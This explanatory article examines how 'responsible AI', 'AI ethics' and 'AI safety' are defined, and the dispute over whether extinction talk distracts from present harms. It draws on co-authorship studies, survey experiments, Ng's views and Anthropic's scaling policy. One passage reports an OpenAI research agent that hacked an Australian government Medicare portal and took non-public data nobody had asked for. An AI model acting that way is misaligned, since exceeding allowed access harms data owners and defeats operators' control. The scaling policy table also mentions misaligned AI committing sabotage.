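# "Responsible AI" and "AI safety": the dispute over catastrophic risk

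## What "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean

"Responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are overlapping labels for work on the harms of artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments draw the lines between them differently, and the name of a field or policy can influence which harms get money and attention. Much of the argument concerns catastrophic risk. Some critics of AI safety hold that talk of human extinction takes attention away from harms that AI causes now (the distraction argument). Others hold that the "responsible AI" framing leaves out the dangers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time (the neglect argument). The computer scientist Andrew Ng has proposed replacing the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI".

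Companies and governments use "responsible AI" to mean developing and using AI according to stated principles, typically fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. A chatbot that gives out a private person's details from its training data would break such principles. AI ethics deals with bias, injustice, accountability, labour, privacy and other social harms, mostly from systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites one of the findings that shaped the field, that a health-care algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care. AI safety is work on preventing harm from AI systems. Historically it has centred on loss of control over advanced AI and on other very large harms, though many people now use the term more broadly. Everyday safety work includes testing whether a language model will tell a user how to make a dangerous chemical.

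Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths after terrorists build a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that pursues goals at odds with human values and takes control of infrastructure or weapons, with irreversible results. A biological attack that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic, but it would not be existential if humanity could recover. Someone can therefore take AI-assisted bioterrorism very seriously and still think extinction by AI is far-fetched.

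### Labels without agreed borders

"Responsible AI" can cover both AI ethics and AI safety, or it can mean AI ethics alone. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the broad meaning, applying the term to all technical and social efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly describes a "Responsible AI community" that had split into an ethics camp and a safety camp by 2023. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses "responsible AI" as a search term for ethics papers, along with "trustworthy AI" and "algorithmic bias". A company's responsible AI policy should deal with biological weapons as well as biased lending if the term has the broad meaning, but readers shouldn't expect it to cover the weapons if the term means only AI ethics.

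The meaning of "AI safety" has changed even more. David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) and a long-time member of the community that fears AI could cause human extinction, describes the changes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026). In Krueger's view, the term caught on around 2015 as a way to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda. The move partly succeeded, but it also let researchers with no special interest in extinction call themselves AI safety researchers, as one of Krueger's fellow research directors did. People worried about extinction then popularised a narrower term, "AI existential safety", to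 counter the dilution. Some also began to use "AI alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its makers or of humanity. By 2026, people were again using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the term also covered a larger set of concerns.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, remembers it differently. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), she says that academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams defined the subject broadly from the start, and that the British institute tried to narrow it to technical issues with future advanced systems. The US government took the broad view. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk". *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023)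 records that this ran from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Both histories can be true, since Krueger is tracing the use of a phrase, while Nelson is describing a body of work.

Fearnley and Habli judge both sides by an older definition of safety. In safety science, the engineering discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial electronics, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Under this definition, systemic injustice and existential risk are both later additions. This is easier to accept for injustice than for extinction, which would harm human health. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as new because it also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value.

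By March 2024, the breadth of the term "AI safety" had become a political worry. Albergotti, then technology editor at Semafor, reported from a meeting of a White House advisory committee, where one attendee feared that grouping disputes over content moderation with measures against bioweapons would make "AI safety" a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' loan algorithms fair. He also guessed that researchers on AI bias were deliberately stretching every such term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, advised people to talk about deepfakes if that is what they mean. Krueger's post suggests the attendee was right to worry. In it, Krueger accuses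 the Trump administration and technology interests of using the association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction, but is unsure how well this has worked.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask which meaning of "AI safety" it would be best to adopt. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Much of AI ethics therefore counts as AI safety, since bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy are harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work on whether power exercised through AI is legitimate, or on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, because its aim is not to reduce harm.

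Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject what they call the Catastrophic Conception, the view that AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. They argue that small and large harms share causes, since a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They also argue that the field will do better if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, rather than giving some projects lower priority in advance. Work on catastrophic risk would still take priority wherever it was expected to prevent the most harm, though they suspect it would not come out ahead.

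The weakness of the practical argument is that it is close to true by definition. It compares a restricted ranking of projects with an ideal one, but real fields do not rank projects ideally, because funders and politics influence the choices. Albergotti's complaint is about real-world constraints like these. The US agency for workplace safety does not also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions, and no single body can handle every effect of AI.

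The everyday meanings of the words don't help much to distinguish the two camps either. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, so "ethics" can't describe only one camp. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing isn't a safety issue for the people it affects. "Near term" and "long term" don't separate the camps either, since bias will be around for the foreseeable future and loss of control may do serious damage within a decade. Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as stereotypes, with overlapping views and internal disagreements.

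### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller tested whether the camps are more than stereotypes by checking how freely researchers and papers cross between them. They started with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. A keyword search, followed by a language model that removed irrelevant papers, left 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety", those that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics", and the remaining 609 "mixed". They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

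Their main result is about homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. They measure it as the share of collaborations that stay within one group. This share would be about 50% if two groups of equal size mixed at random, and 100% if the groups never worked together. In the network, it was 83.1%.

This separation is real, but it shows less about the whole research community than it seems to, because the published figures appear to have no separate category for authors who work in both fields. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% were mixed, meaning that their papers included keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' are within their own group. For every link between the fields, those shares imply 2.77 links among safety authors and 2.14 among ethics authors. If every counted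 link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, the overall share within groups is (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%, which exactly matches the reported figure. The calculation therefore probably either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to one side, although they are the people most likely to collaborate across the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results they count authors instead of papers, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the network having a few very prolific co-authors,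 whatever their field.

Their measure of distance is better evidence of a gap, though imperfect. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But ethics authors are also scattered among themselves, as only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs connect within five steps.

One weakness of the study is that it used keywords to label papers as safety or ethics. It counted "AI transparency" as a safety term and "transparency" alone as an ethics term, so a paper's label could depend on its wording. The language model removed papers that belonged to neither field, but keywords still determined how the remaining papers were labeled. The study also left out preprints and journals.

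The relative size of the fields depends on how they are defined. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, mostly the same ones Roytburg and Miller used, over the same years. They limited safety to misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and put general robustness and explainability in a separate category. They found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, whereas Roytburg and Miller had found almost equal numbers. Safety was growing much faster, from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 6.0%. But few of the safety papers were about catastrophe. Only 28 were mainly about biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, deceptive AI or methods for controlling it. Most of the rest dealt with the inner workings of models, attacks that expose their weaknesses, and alignment training. Catastrophic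 risk may have motivated some of that work, and Silva and Oduro did not count preprints and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. Half of the 3,555 papers they studied are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The other half are safety papers from an earlier peer-reviewed collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores below 3 counted as low, and the combinations of high and low scores give four types of paper. Nineteen papers were left out because their full text was unavailable.

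| Treatment of the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real engagement | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Sets both fields' concerns side by side | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Joins the two in a shared problem | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Attacks the other field | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

95.4% of the papers do not engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring does not separate papers that refuse to engage from papers to which the other field is irrelevant. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise gets the lowest score because it never mentions ethics. About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at least once, but most of those still count as not engaging, because a passing citation is not enough.

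Attacks are rare on both sides. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely to make them, but that ratio is based on only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, and counts that small depend heavily on who scores the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The results also depend on the choice of sources. The ethics papers all come from two conferences, while the safety papers come largely from hand-picked laboratories and authors. *Measuring the Machine* notes that the two camps also argue on social media and in public wagers, which the paper counts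 don't cover.

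## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The public dispute between the two camps intensified in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bristow and colleagues recall that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the March letter came from researchers working on AI's risks to society. These critics thought the letter focused on speculation and overlooked harms the industry was already causing.

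In June 2023 the journal *Nature* took their side in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that the doomsday story feeds a race between nations to build AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. The editorial also argued that the story lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru went further in June 2023, calling the extinction story a diversion tactic by the same people who had put large sums into AI companies.

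Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the case at more length in 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse company laboratories of publishing junk science that points regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies' warnings about their own products belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

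Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make a milder version of the argument. They say that existential risk attracts headlines, so people give it too much weight, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate on the ethics of their own products. In their view, the fixation on existential risk from AI draws attention away from AI's present harms, from existential risks with other causes, such as drug-resistant infections, and from the possibility that AI could reduce such risks. But they want a "wide-angle lens" that includes extinction, and they suggest assessing it with ordinary hazard analysis. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, while still learning about the existential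 one.

These versions differ on whether the danger is real. Hanna and Bender call it a fantasy, partly because they hold that language models understand nothing and cannot reason. Models have become far more capable since then, so that part of their case is much weaker now. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the dismissive version by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For a technology that could end the species, Price suggests a limit no looser than commercial aviation's, which is roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. To dismiss the danger, a journal would need to be at least that confident that the disaster won't happen.

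Price anticipates the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster, and replies that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. Hanna and Bender would not trust many of those experts, so the argument again depends on whose judgement to accept. A low bar for taking a risk seriously also doesn't determine how much time or money it should get, which is the question Jecker and colleagues ask.

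In a post that OODA Loop quotes, Bender also objects that calling the dispute a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics is ahistorical, because the word implies a whole that later broke apart. *Measuring the Machine* describes such a split. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network can't settle whether it occurred, because its papers go back only to 2020. If Bender is right, the two fields never shared a budget from which extinction research could take money, so any diversion would have to happen among outsiders, such as journalists, legislators and foundations.

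### Testing the links

Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews, without attributing every step to any one critic. It runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, while arguing for self-regulation;
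   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders aim legislation at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the pause letter. Jecker and colleagues' worry about interested parties therefore applies to their paper too, and the evidence for each link is worth examining separately.

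Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to the AI Index, an annual report on the field. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. They are probably right about most of the growth, but talk of all-powerful machines may have added to it, and any such effect would be very hard to measure. Even if it did, some of the extra money could have gone towards fixing present problems.

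Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside executives. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that the executives owe their prominence to wealth and power they already had.

Events in late 2026 fit this argument less well. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei outlined a law for frontier laboratories, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation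 to its own advantage, for instance through rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

Executives do lead this discussion, and in this case they did so by stressing danger. But Amodei was asking for binding law, which is the opposite of the self-regulation in the premise. Regulatory capture is also a different complaint from distraction, because a law could protect Anthropic from competitors without reducing anyone's work on biased lending. To show that Amodei's plan was also a distraction, a critic would have to show that legislators who took it up dropped something else to make room for it.

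The evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin on both sides. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's response in February 2024 to biased and historically inaccurate images produced by its Gemini model. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. But a company apologising for a scandal does not choose the topic. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If true, this counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted such risks discussed as widely as possible. A company could still publicise distant dangers while keeping quiet about its own failings.

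The critics' argument is harder to defend when applied to government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, though he signed a narrower law on frontier models the following year. These cases refute the claim that politicians attend only to the future, but nobody knows what politicians would have passed if no one had mentioned extinction.

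Swoboda and colleagues question whether the four effects lead to distraction. They reply that attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to others, because a large danger can prompt people to look at many ways in which a technology goes wrong. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias and toxic text from training data may be a priority for someone worried about today's models but nearly useless against a superintelligent one.

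This case against the argument is good, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Talk of extinction could distract people without having any of the four effects, for example if young researchers chose to work on loss of control because it sounded more important than auditing welfare software.

### Headlines and public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

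Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content and not in tone. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI on up to three measures:

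- capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years;
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability measure. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that it mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

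The existential headlines raised the capability rating for existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings, with p-values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
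|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything the headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Only the rating of impact in Study 2 fell, by 0.42 points. The adjusted p-value for that drop is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and someone who had read only Study 2 could reasonably have taken it as evidence of distraction.

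Study 3 did not replicate the fall. Its estimate and unadjusted p-value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2. But the two results differ by more than chance would easily explain, and the studies differed too. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one statement per category of risk, whereas those in Study 3 rated them all. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction fits these results better than the flat denial in their title.

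In June 2024, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

A survey like this provides little evidence about how talk of extinction affects budgets, laws or experts' time. A respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't spend it on facial recognition, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two causes. Only a few people make these choices, and they hear about extinction from lobbyists and colleagues for years, whereas the survey's respondents read five headlines in one sitting. We also can't tell from the rapid growth in safety papers what the new safety researchers would otherwise have studied.

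### Summits, grants and expert priorities

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" in international governance between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that dominated the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among rich democracies. To fill the gap, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. The review is good evidence that the research exists, but it does not measure the gap, because they did not analyse the summit's or the G7's documents in the same way.

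Swoboda and colleagues rely on the work of Grunewald, who in 2023 looked in five areas for signs that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp, but reported some results that support the other side.

Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, covered present harms at length, and in the months after the extinction statement members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. The British summit gave more attention to existential risk. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with related subjects, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought it natural for an international meeting to choose global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than litter.

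Grunewald then used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with increases of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 in interest in Emily Bender, and with a decrease of 0.3 in interest in copyright. Grunewald named copyright as the only harm that might have lost attention, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. All these figures depend on a simple causal model that Grunewald admitted was wrong in detail.

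Prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it, and some gained them faster. Funding did not fall either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. But grants take months to arrange, so a change in funders' attitudes in the spring might not have affected funding by the autumn.

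Grunewald's last comparison, with environmentalism, supports neither side. People often say that nobody complains about climate change distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald was less sure, and suspected that the few people who care only about those problems do complain.

The two accounts are compatible because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues write about two international processes, while most of Grunewald's evidence comes from American policy, philanthropy and the internet. Existential risk could have taken up most of the agenda at the 2023 British summit at Bletchley Park without the Algorithmic Justice League losing a grant. Grunewald's evidence does not cover the years since, in which the money in AI and the politics around it have changed a great deal.

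More recent evidence on experts comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Among other questions, the experts chose the three of 24 risks that most worried them for the next five years:

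| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralization of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.6% |

The first and last of these are typical concerns of AI safety, and the three in between are closer to AI ethics. Each expert had only three choices, so the question forced a trade-off that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not. But a panel split evenly between two hostile camps could produce the same mixture, so the totals alone don't show that individual experts care about both.

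The experts who rated severity also saw a chance of catastrophe in risks from both sides of the dispute. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, centralization of power 18.0% and false information 12.8%. The survey counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

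### When present harms accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the separation between present harms and existential risk on which the distraction argument depends. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe comes abruptly, typically when a superintelligent system escapes control. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

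Kasirzadeh illustrates the slower route with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has eroded trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, governments respond to resistance to surveillance with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. A society weakened in these ways could collapse after a shock that a healthier one would survive.

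If Kasirzadeh is right, work on manipulation or surveillance is also work on existential risk, so it makes little sense to say that one distracts from the other. Even someone worried only about extinction would have a reason to fund research on disinformation. Kasirzadeh's argument challenges people on both sides who treat the two kinds of risk as separate by definition. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious".

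The argument shows that such a route is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie, and until they are known nobody can tell whether a given harm is bringing collapse closer. The 2040 scenario also includes bioterrorism, so it relies partly on a harm that AI ethics does not usually study. Kasirzadeh also accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. A biased health-care algorithm may never threaten civilisation, and the people it harms would still have to compete for attention with those who fear a superintelligent machine.

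## The argument that "responsible AI" leaves out catastrophic risk, and what company policies cover

Andrew Ng shares the critics' impatience with talk of extinction and wants to change the vocabulary to discourage it. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ng welcomed the speech in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025) and argued for dropping the term "AI safety". He argues that only applications of AI can be unsafe, just as a laptop can be used for good or harm but is itself neither safe nor unsafe. He wants to eliminate harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography, misinformation and addictive apps, and prefers "responsible AI" because it puts the duty on the people who build and use them. He also thinks the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park slowed European AI by wasting time on "science-fiction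 AI fears".

Ng accepts that some technologies can be unsafe even when people use them carefully. A badly built aeroplane is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot, and he puts cars, blenders, dialysis machines and power plants in the same class. But he gives little reason for putting AI with laptops instead, except that it has many applications. A machine with many uses can still be badly made, and manufacturers have recalled millions of laptop batteries that could catch fire. Ng's list of harmful applications also includes "potentially unsafe medical diagnoses", which fit better with the aeroplane, because a diagnostic system that misses tumours is dangerous even when a careful doctor uses it.

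The neglect argument starts from the aeroplane example. If a model can be dangerous because of how its developers trained it, a definition of responsible AI that looks only at applications leaves out that danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes this kind of hazard in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers make most of these choices before any customer has thought of an application. Amodei is not answering Ng, however, and he runs a company that sells such models.

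Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University has a different complaint, about speed. He edited the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a report drafted by OpenAI's Deep Research tool. The report argues that responsible AI frameworks rely on ethics boards, public consultation and voluntary principles, which all need time and openness. The frameworks can't keep up if AI systems improve themselves every few months inside secretive laboratories. The report concludes that they are insufficient alone, though not obsolete.

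The same report gives evidence that Ng's version of responsible AI is unusually narrow. The European Union's 2019 expert guidelines included "technical robustness and safety" among their seven requirements, and the British government's AI principles also include safety. The history of the EU's AI Act more directly supports the argument that responsible AI neglects catastrophic risk. The original proposal focused on particular uses of AI, banning some and regulating others as high-risk. After powerful general-purpose models appeared, legislators added duties for the companies that make them, because a model with thousands of possible uses did not fit rules written for particular uses.

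An incident in June 2026 offers a small test of both views. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "completely unacceptable" but described the direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

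A review of the application would have found nothing wrong, since research on medical spending is an ordinary use. Ng could reply that OpenAI was the irresponsible party, because it ran an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and let it reach other people's computers. That describes the mistake fairly, but to avoid it, OpenAI's staff needed to know that the model could hack a server and might do so if it couldn't get data another way. Those are facts about the model, just as a weak wing is a fact about an aeroplane. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training and evaluation runs, so the agent was apparently not yet part of any product.

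The breach is weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, but it does show that a model can do harm nobody requested. The Australian government's review recommends making it a criminal offence for a company to develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would fit both views, because it would hold people responsible, as Ng wants, for a hazard in the model itself.

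### "Responsible scaling"

Other people have used the word "responsible" for the very dangers that Ng considers science fiction. In September 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the term "responsible scaling policy". Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. Anthropic published the first such policy that month. In its early form, the policy worked like this:

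1. Anthropic names a dangerous capability, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
2. It tests its models to see whether they are near the threshold.
3. Before a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic puts a matching set of safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, it stops training or releasing more powerful models until they are.

The fourth step committed Anthropic to act on the risks the policy listed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

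The name "responsible scaling policy" was contentious from the start. In October 2023 Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that it presumes scaling is responsible, which was the question in dispute. Campos also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that a company should first say how much risk is tolerable, as standard risk management requires, and then show that it stays below that level. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies the same month in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger argued that anyone calling for a stop to AI development should say what would allow it to start again, and that a scaling policy sets conditions for both stopping and resuming that companies might agree to.

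Campos's complaint about the name is fair, since opponents of drilling would not consider "responsible drilling" a neutral title for a policy. Hubinger's defence is about the contents and depends on the fourth step.

### What the policy requires now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It has four thresholds:

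| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or strengthen existing filters, access controls, testing and security |
| New chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats |
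| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A system has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the system's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring of it and the overall risk |
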